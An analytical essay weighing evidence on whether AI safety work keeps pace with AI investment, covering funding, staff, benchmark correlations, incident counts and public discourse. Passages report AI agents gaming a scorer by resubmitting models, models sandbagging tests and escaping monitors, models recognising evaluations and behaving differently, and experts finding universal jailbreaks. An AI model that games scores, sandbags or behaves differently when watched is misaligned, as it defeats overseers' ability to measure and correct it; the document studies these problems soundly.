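The 2026 row uses capital expenditure instead of corporate AI investment, so it can't be used to tell whether safety spending grew faster than AI investment after 2025. The first three rows all use corporate AI investment, but they count safety money differently. The early figures include company researchers. The 2025 figure leaves out companies and governments, which lowers it, but it also includes multi-year commitments and covers a wider range of work, which raises it. These differences could plausibly change the ratio by a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold fall.

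The view that investment is outrunning safety work is right about the dollar gap, which widened from about $19 billion to about $581 billion over the decade. But safety funding probably grew at a faster rate than AI investment in that time, so it probably rose as a share of investment.

The figures for 2025 alone support this view better. Coefficient's commitments rose 109% that year while corporate AI investment rose 130%, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving fell from $41 million to $35 million. Longview more than doubled what it directed to AI safety, but safety funding as a whole may still have grown slightly more slowly than investment. The near-tripling of Coefficient's commitments in 2026 could reverse that, depending on how much investors put in over the full year.

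A ratio given without its numerator, denominator and year is best ignored, because nobody can check it. Even sourced figures can change when they are repeated. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a later summary of the field, gives the 2017 estimate of safety spending as about $9 million, but the original page has $10.5 million.

### Counting people instead of dollars

An independent analysis from September 2025 estimated that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 400 in the same analyst's 2022 estimate. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on governance, policy, advocacy and similar subjects.

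The analyst used Google's Gemini Deep Research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The list has 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, each with a founding year and one staff estimate. An exponential curve fitted to the technical organisations from 2010 to 2025 gave annual growth of 21% in staff and 24% in the number of organisations. At 21%, technical staff would double about every three and a half years.

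The two headline totals imply much faster growth, about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, partly because the 2025 list includes groups that the first count missed. The technical organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 400 staff, compared with the 300 that the analyst estimated in 2022.

The fitted growth rate of 21%, by contrast, may well be too low for the organisations on the list. If the curve rests on the published list, which gives only one staff figure for each organisation, it counts older organisations at their 2025 size from the year they opened. Google DeepMind would then have had 30 safety researchers in 2010, but the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that DeepMind had three or four at the end of 2016. Starting the curve too high makes growth look too slow.

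The list also has smaller errors in both directions. It includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that perhaps only a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff did relevant work, and the analyst accepted that some estimates might be too high.

The list's biggest weakness is that it misses people who do technical safety work at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that there are many such people, and suggested Chinese research institutes as one place to look. The analyst agreed that the count was really of people at AI safety organisations. The gap is probably large, since most of the growth in conference papers on safety came from outside those organisations. The list may therefore understate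 the field's growth as well as its size. Its figures for staff inside AI companies are also rough, and company staff need separate evidence.

One reader replied that capabilities staff seemed to be growing faster, by perhaps 30–40% a year. The reader noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, new companies had entered, and the number of machine-learning papers was roughly doubling every two years. If both that guess and the 21% figure are right, the safety share of technical staff is falling by 7–14% a year.

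The guess is reasonable but imprecise. Company headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and safety staff, and they tend to grow quickly once a company has a popular product. Doubling every two years means 41% annual growth, while accepted papers at the three large conferences grew by about 29%. The growth rate for safety staff is no more certain, so headcounts only weakly support the view that safety is falling behind.

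### Whether unequal money means unequal effort

Even if the ratio of 1,100 to one were exactly right, it wouldn't mean that 1,100 times as much effort goes into AI as into making it safe. Most of the money on the AI side, and nearly all capital expenditure, pays for chips, buildings and power equipment, whereas safety research consists mainly of people reading, thinking, writing code and running experiments that are small by industry standards.

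In OpenAI's case, the imbalance between investment and safety work looks far smaller in people than in dollars. The $40 billion it raised in its 2025 round was about 80 times that year's philanthropic giving to AI safety, while its 3,000 employees were fewer than three times the 1,100 people on the safety list. Neither comparison is exact, because OpenAI will spend the money over several years and many of its employees don't do research.

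Data centres also run products that people already use, so not all of their computing goes towards more capable models. The Business Times reports that Meta warned investors about how much computing its new app, Muse, requires, and that revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48% in a year. Chips used to run these products add to the number of systems that need safeguards, but they do much less than chips in a research cluster to speed up the next generation of models.

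Spending can also be a misleading measure of safety work. The Centre for Effective Altruism noted in 2017 that when a researcher moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI, the recorded cost might rise about tenfold without a matching change in what the researcher achieved. It assumed that each researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that price, the $508 million of philanthropic giving in 2025 would have paid for about 1,700 people for a year. The staff list contains only 1,100, and some of them work for companies or governments that need no grants. Gaps in the list and multi-year grants explain part of the difference, and higher pay probably does too.

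Salaries are likely to take up a larger share of safety funding. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. When qualified people are scarce, doubling grants can raise wages before it raises output. Safety funding in 2026 may therefore grow considerably faster than safety work.

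Computing prices have probably moved the other way. Our World in Data notes that training an AI system has become much cheaper, so a dollar spent on chips buys more computing than it used to. Comparing dollars therefore understates how quickly computing has grown relative to safety staff, which supports the view that safety is being left behind.

The main objection to treating safety as labour is that safety researchers also need computing. To find out whether a model will misbehave during a long task, they have to run it through many long tasks. To test whether a training method prevents deception, they have to train models with and without it, ideally models large enough for the result to apply to the ones people use. Coefficient's list of things its grantees should ask for includes larger computing budgets as well as higher salaries. In October 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing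 that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. That is $50 million a year, compared with the £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year that the UK government had planned for its entire AI Security Institute.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of research. Mathematical work on alignment needs very little computing, and Coefficient recently granted $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety. Testing existing models takes a moderate amount of computing. Almost no one except the companies that build frontier models can run experiments that involve training them from scratch, however many researchers a charity can hire. The gap in dollars constrains that kind of work. For most other safety research, the number of skilled people is a better guide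 to how much gets done, and the ratio of a thousand to one greatly exaggerates the imbalance.

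## The view that volume says little about safety

Counts of papers, dollars and staff measure the effort put into making AI safer. People who distrust these measures want to know whether AI systems fail less often, and less badly, as they become more capable. They would judge AI as they would a hospital, which has not become safer if it doubles its spending on infection control and still has just as many infections. By that standard, a conference paper is at best a step towards safety, and a news article about AI risk only reflects people's worry.

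Volume can also rise for reasons unrelated to failures. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, describes three. Work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to count as safety research, even if it would pass as ordinary capabilities research with different framing and authors. Companies under public or regulatory pressure have a reason to present capability gains as safety progress. Researchers who apply for grants have the same incentive, which has presumably grown along with safety funding.

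A position paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), adds that reproducibility failures are concentrated among the most consequential safety claims. If outsiders can't reproduce a result that governments rely on, its publication is weak evidence that anyone has made a system safer.

This argument applies to pessimists too. If volume is poor evidence, neither a rising share of safety papers nor a thousand dollars spent on AI for every dollar spent on safety shows whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous. Both sides would have to look at how the systems behave, which is much harder than counting papers or dollars.

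### Correlating safety scores with capability

Researchers usually measure a model's behaviour with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model may do better on a safety benchmark because its developers worked on safety, or simply because it knows more and reasons better. *Safetywashing* separates the two possibilities in three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on capability benchmarks. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The researchers rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
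2. Extract one capability score per model. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differ most. This single combination captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models.
3. Correlate each safety benchmark with the capability score. The researchers set up every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then compared the two rankings of the models using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

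For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. The researchers considered correlations below 0.4 low.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |
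| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Handling questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
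| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. On some of the others, more capable models did worse.

The correlations in the middle of the table are less certain. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction about one time in twenty, and the models were not fully independent because several came from the same developers. The results for bias and jailbreaks are therefore hard to distinguish from no relationship. Correlations above 0.6 or below −0.6 are much harder to attribute to chance.

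More capable models were better at recognising ethical problems in ETHICS, but no better at avoiding harm in MACHIAVELLI's games. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, describes the same gap between recognising harm and avoiding it in newer systems. In several of the benchmarks, AI agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

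The choice of scoring rule can also turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, adds two quantities together:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\left[(p_C - C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[p_C(1-p_C)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's stated confidence and $p_C$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the refinement term is smaller for the more accurate model. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while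 a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better Brier score and claim progress on honesty about uncertainty without having made any.

Something similar happened with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Its ambiguous questions test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. A companion set gives enough context to answer, so it mainly tests comprehension. Scores on this set had a 0.77 correlation with capability. BBQ's creators presented the set as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported higher scores on it as a safety result.

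The study left out transparency, which includes interpretability, because transparency had no well-established benchmarks. The correlation test therefore doesn't cover interpretability, the largest subfield in the three-conference count.

### How the 2024 result has held up

The models in the study are now well out of date. The strongest included Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. In a summary of the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers warned that the correlations could change. Truthfulness scores had tracked scale less closely among weaker models, and the researchers thought sycophancy scores might also come to track scale more closely as models improved.

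A reader of that summary, who writes as nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much the scores vary. If every model scored between 70 and 71 on some benchmark, a company would have nothing to advertise, even if the scores correlated perfectly with capability. This is a fair criticism of using correlation alone to detect safetywashing, though it matters less for benchmarks like TruthfulQA, where scores rose steeply with capability.

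The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a preprint by independent researchers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, mostly as agents that take actions with tools, and measured their capability with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at 40 retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the group to about 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks moved to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks to 0.34, but they still had too few models to be confident that either had really changed.

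Their results also show how easily this kind of test can mislead. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. On the R-Judge benchmark, a program that automatically labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

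Other recent studies disagree about whether more capable models are safer. The 2026 review found several benchmarks on which more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. It found that more capable models were generally safer, but that open-weight models (those anyone can download) still relied on unchecked assumptions and went along with users who steered them towards harm.

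Some safety scores correlate with capability and others don't, a broad finding from 2024 that still holds. Which benchmarks do seems to depend on the behaviour tested, the scoring rule and the models, so a list from 2024 is unreliable for the systems of 2026.

### Whether safety gained through capability counts

One reply is that safety improvements still count when they come from greater capability. A doctor who uses AI to summarise medical records needs summaries without invented diagnoses, and it makes no difference to the patient whether a safety team or a larger training run eliminated those errors.

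*Safetywashing* partly agrees, granting that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. It recommends leaving the problems that scale will solve to capabilities researchers and spending safety effort on the rest. If that is right, a shortage of safety papers does little harm in the first group of problems but could do a lot in the second, and a total for the whole field doesn't show which group has the shortage.

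The reply is much weaker for misuse. The WMDP results mean that as models gained general knowledge, they also gained knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may do worse than GPT-2 on a safety benchmark because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon. Better truthfulness scores therefore don't show whether overall risk has fallen.

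It is also unclear how much of this safety results from capability itself. The companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a positive correlation between capability and safety even if capability contributed nothing. *LPS-Bench* lists safety tuning among the likely reasons why the more capable proprietary models did well. Some of the safety that looks like a by-product of scale may result from unpublished safety work.

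### Expert effort needed to defeat safeguards

Direct measures of technical progress, such as how long an expert takes to get round a model's safeguards, avoid some of these problems. Since attackers will look for the weakest point, this time is a better measure of protection against misuse than the model's average behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the newest figures of this kind, covering models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

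That is a large improvement, but it compares only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. The experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. Simple, widely available methods worked on some recent models, and the same model could be much easier to attack on other subjects. Progress on open-weight models has been slower, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its safeguards. The measure also depends on the experts, who may get faster with practice or better tools even if the safeguards stay the same.

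The institute's findings partly contradict the view that inputs are a poor guide to safety. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money companies put into building and testing them. Effort does seem to improve safety here, but it is spent inside companies on particular products, so counts of conference papers and philanthropic grants barely capture it.

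### How much of a known failure a method removes

If a failure already has good benchmarks, researchers can measure how much of it a new training method removes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, they picked a small open model with a lot of room to improve.

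Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, write it up as a short paper and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

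If a model resisted pressure to lie in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

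The best methods reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. In the researchers' comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After about six hours of searching on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans had one attempt and saw no results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. This isn't a direct comparison, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as one.

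The check on whether the methods preserved the models' capabilities was weak. A model could lose up to about 11 to 13 percentage points on a capability benchmark and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

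The larger limitation is that agents can only improve what people already know how to measure. New failures have no benchmarks, and some may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which makes experiments on them slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Their study also shows why paper counts can mislead. The agents wrote 1,601 short papers, more than the 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026, at a cost of about $4 an hour per agent. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. If agents start submitting work like this to conferences, the number of safety papers could multiply with little increase in the number of ideas. Volume was of some use here, because the agents found methods that worked by trying many variations. But the number of papers would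 have been the same if every method had failed. The evidence of progress came from the tests on unseen benchmarks and larger models.

### Finding faults that a model hides

Revealing a fault that a model conceals is a harder test of safety research. The UK AI Security Institute studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so appears less dangerous than it is. Its researchers told some models to sandbag and trained others to imitate weaker models. They then tried to detect the sandbagging with an automated monitor, which read the model's answers and written reasoning, and with a probe, an interpretability tool that looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity.

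On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitor became less accurate as the tasks got harder. This favours interpretability, because looking inside the model revealed something that its answers did not. But both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with outside tools. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on difficult tasks, and these can look like sandbagging. Models trained to imitate weaker ones were also harder to detect than models that had only been given an instruction.

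Results like these probably overstate how well the tools would work on a real fault. The researchers planted the sandbagging themselves, so they knew what they were looking for and had examples to train the probes on. Nobody would have such examples for an accidental fault that no one had thought of.

The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models that had decided to underperform without being told to, and found none. This is only partly reassuring, because the search used an automated monitor that read the models' written reasoning, and methods of this kind did worse as tasks became harder.

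### Incident counts

Incident counts come closest to what people ultimately care about, because they record harm outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022.

Without a matching figure for how much people use AI, these counts can't show whether incidents rose or fell relative to use. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by 22%. If use grew by only a quarter, they rose by 24%.

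The method of collection affects incident counts even more. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which improves the quality of the records but favours prominent cases in English-language media. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's 2025 average of about 30 a month.

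Both collections rely on journalists, so the counts would rise if newspapers covered AI more closely, even if the systems did no more harm. An incident count therefore partly measures public discussion. It also gives a minor error the same weight as a major attack, and it can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which is the kind of harm much safety research is meant to prevent.

### Measures that have worsened

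Some measures have worsened. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in disclosure about training data, computing and the effects of models after release. Disclosure alone doesn't make a model safer, but outsiders find it harder to check safety claims without it. Stanford HAI also found that nearly all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report much on responsible AI benchmarks.

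Improving one kind of safety can make another worse. Recent studies cited by Stanford HAI found that training for safety can reduce accuracy and training for privacy can reduce fairness. In 2024, *Safetywashing* found that the chat versions of models had calibration errors about 11.5% higher on average than the base versions. The training that turned these models into assistants seems to have made them worse at judging their own uncertainty.

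Monitoring could also become harder as models become more capable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a bad plan. The UK AI Security Institute warns that more capable models may be able to do complicated tasks with fewer written steps. A monitor would then have less to read on the tasks where a hidden plan could do the most damage.

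### Models that recognise tests

Nearly all of these measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, but the 2026 international report found that models increasingly distinguish between the two. In a few of the records the UK AI Security Institute examined, models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

Even partial recognition can create the appearance of progress. Suppose a model fails in a proportion $f$ of real cases, recognises a proportion $r$ of tests and behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. The failure rate that researchers measure is then

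$$m = (1-r)f$$

If an older model fails 10% of the time and recognises no tests, researchers measure a 10% failure rate. If its successor recognises 60% of tests and passes those, but otherwise still fails 10% of the time, they measure 4%. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, although the real rate hasn't changed. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 4% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the real rate.

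This undermines some measures more than others. Benchmarks and simulated conversations are affected most, because they are often artificial enough for a model to detect. Incident counts avoid the problem because they come from real use, but they have all the weaknesses of news coverage. Expert attacks on safeguards probably fall in between, because the experts send much the same requests as a real attacker would, so a model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

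Researchers can try to correct for test recognition. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this raised the Opus model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. They rejected any method that made the Opus model significantly more aware of being tested, so that Sonnet 5 couldn't raise the score by teaching it to recognise the audit. This filter would still miss a model that recognised the audit without showing it.

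## How fast public discussion of AI safety has grown

People talk about AI safety far more than they did before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they also talk far more about AI in general. To tell how much of the growth is specific to safety, one needs both the number of safety mentions and their share of all AI mentions. For example, if AI coverage triples and safety's share of it rises by a fifth, safety coverage grows 3.6-fold, mostly because there is more coverage of AI overall.

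Few researchers have separated discussion of AI safety from discussion of AI in general. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which reviews research on how people make sense of AI, describes the large-scale study of AI discourse as still relatively small. Most of the available data series either report only raw volume or count all talk of AI. The rest measure something close to safety, such as "risk", "danger" or "incidents".

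### News articles

The longest news series covers 30 years of AI articles in *The New York Times* but ends years before ChatGPT was released. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, including about 200 in British newspapers, where the first appeared in 2007. The number began to climb around 2017 and rose sharply in 2023. These are raw counts, which Nerlich did not compare with the number of articles about AI.

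*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles about AI from before and after ChatGPT using "frames", which are concepts such as warning or being at risk that particular words bring to mind. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards. Warnings roughly tripled as a share of all frames in the text. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining which ones they meant, so part of the increase came from vague references.

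The most up-to-date source is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which at the start of December 2026 listed about 19,533 events in which AI had caused harm or plausibly could. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and neither. Because the OECD starts with all AI events, it can calculate the share that are incidents or hazards as well as the total. It estimates that there are about 1,000 AI events a day, of which around 10 are incidents or hazards, although the same page also gives an average of 30.

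That share has not been rising. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD talk from January, reported that the number of incidents was increasing while their rate per AI event remained stable. On the monitor's page, the OECD says incidents are getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news than before.

The danger-language study and the OECD could both be right. An article can contain a warning without reporting any event that the OECD would count. The two sources also cover different periods, so the share of worried coverage may have jumped after ChatGPT and then levelled off.

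The OECD defines a hazard so broadly that its figures include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events since, so comparisons across that date need care.

Total coverage can also stay flat while its subjects change greatly. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and others decline. More coverage of one theme, such as deepfakes, can leave less room for others, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

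Catastrophic risk seems to be a small part of this coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, found that articles about short-term risks increased sharply from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles had no central argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted 16,312 articles from around the world into six kinds of risk, and about half fell under "societal risks". Both studies focus on the years just after ChatGPT's release, and neither covers 2026.

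### Web searches

Google Trends is the easiest measure to look up, but it is easy to misread. Google divides the searches for a phrase by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. A value of 50 means half the peak share of searches, but it doesn't show how many people searched for the phrase, and it might represent thousands of searches or millions. Canback (2026), in *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, warns that the scale has no meaning beyond relative positions.

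The result is a share of all searches, not of searches about AI. Suppose that searches for "AI safety" rise from 1 to 2 per million while searches for "AI" rise from 1,000 to 4,000 per million. The "AI safety" line doubles, even though searches for "AI safety" have fallen from 0.1% to 0.05% of the number for "AI". Putting both terms on one chart would show this in principle, but "AI" is so much more popular that the "AI safety" line would lie almost flat along the bottom.

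Even simple search trends can be hard to interpret. In 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong asked *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* after noticing that Google searches for both phrases had jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and returned the next day to their earlier trend of steady growth. One reply suggested a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems as the cause, but the consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and the person who suggested it doubted that it fitted the end date. Public interest rarely starts and stops so abruptly. A change in Google's data or a burst of automated searches seems at least as likely, and in either case the peak would have little to do with public concern.

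Google's search data go back to 2004 and anyone can extend the chart to the present, but users have to choose the phrases. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann) compiles a different Google series that lists whatever searches are surging at the time, so users don't have to choose phrases in advance. The archive covers 125 countries but ends on 3 January 2026, before the events for which it would be most useful here.

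### Parliaments and legislatures

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the AI Index, reports 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024. That was 21% more than in 2023 and over nine times as many as in 2016. The count includes mentions of AI on any subject, such as promises to build data centres, so it does not measure discussion of safety alone.

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. They found that attention to AI rose between 2023 and 2026, although speeches on AI and work still made up less than 1% of all speeches in 2026. Any rise in discussion of AI safety over those years would therefore partly reflect growing attention to AI in general.

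The study focuses on AI and work, and on that topic it also records the responses politicians proposed. Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of these responses, while regulation and restriction made up 21.8%. Even the second group is mostly not about safety in the sense of preventing serious harm, since it includes robot taxes and a say for workers in how employers use algorithms. These figures suggest that when politicians talk more about AI, much of the extra talk is in favour of it.

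Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The number fell by 22% from 2023 to 2025 but remained more than five times as high as before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into 12 subjects, but safety is not one of them, and the largest, "general AI governance", could include both supporters and opponents of new rules. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the one that began in 2025.

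Counting laws has a similar drawback. American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, but that count includes Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict the use of computers and AI tools. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's list, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, recorded inquiries, resolutions and other activity in 68 countries by May 2026. It shows which parliaments are active, but it is not a yearly series and does not single out safety.

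### Risk disclosures in company filings

Company reports separate volume and share most clearly. British companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports, and the format changes little from year to year. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to read the passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies.

| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Risk reports as a share of AI reports |
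|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.8% | 2.8% | 14% |
| 2025 | 65.5% | 41.2% | 63% |
| 2026 (339 reports so far) | 77.3% | 66.4% | 86% |

The number of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025. If the share in the last column had stayed at 14%, the increase in reports mentioning AI would have raised the number to only about 144. So most of the increase came from companies becoming more likely to mention risk when they mentioned AI. As a share of all reports, mentions of AI risk grew by 71% a year, compared with 27% for mentions of AI.

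Companies reacted later than newspapers. The share of their reports mentioning AI risk rose only from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023, because most reports published in 2023 covered 2022. It then tripled to 30.4% in 2024. The 2026 figure is provisional, and companies that publish early may differ from the rest.

However, many of the AI risks that companies report are not safety problems. The most common category in 2025 was competitive or strategic risk, which appeared in 27.4% of all reports and would include a retailer's fear that a rival will use AI better. Cybersecurity followed at 25.7%, and much of that does concern misuse, such as phishing messages written with AI. The ten categories do not include loss of human control. Jaworski and Sutton found only seven reports in the whole collection that disclosed actual harm from AI.

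Most of the disclosures also contained little information. The researchers rated the AI risk disclosure in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports as substantive, meaning that it described how the harm could happen and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their method may be slightly too strict, because they rated each report by its most common type of passage, so a report with one detailed passage among several generic ones would fail. But the gap between 41.2% and 4.3% is too wide for that rule to explain much of it. Lawyers and accountants can raise the count by copying a standard sentence about AI from one report to the next.

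The classifier is a smaller concern because its errors are too small to produce a fifteen-fold rise. In a check against 474 passages marked by a person, it found 97% of the risk mentions, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk did mention risk.

American companies also mention AI more often in their annual filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of 10-K filings that mention AI rose from 13% in 2020 to 51% in 2024, and the average number of sentences on AI in those filings rose from 5 to 9. These figures include all mentions of AI, favourable or not.

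### Specialist forums and opinion surveys

No regular count of safety posts seems to exist for specialist forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, for 2026 or earlier years. Even a good count would be difficult to use, because it would partly reflect how strictly moderators filter posts and how many people write with the help of a chatbot. The Alignment Forum exists to discuss AI alignment, so safety's share of its AI posts is already close to 100% and can barely rise.

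Surveys measure what people think, whether or not they talk about it. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about the benefits of AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10% in France and Germany and 4% in the United States. Optimism and nervousness can rise together, as Stanford HAI reports they did worldwide in 2025. As more people use AI, more of them may form opinions of both kinds, so a survey that asks only about benefits or only about risks can miss part of the change. Neither set of results covers 2026.

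### How the search phrase changes the result

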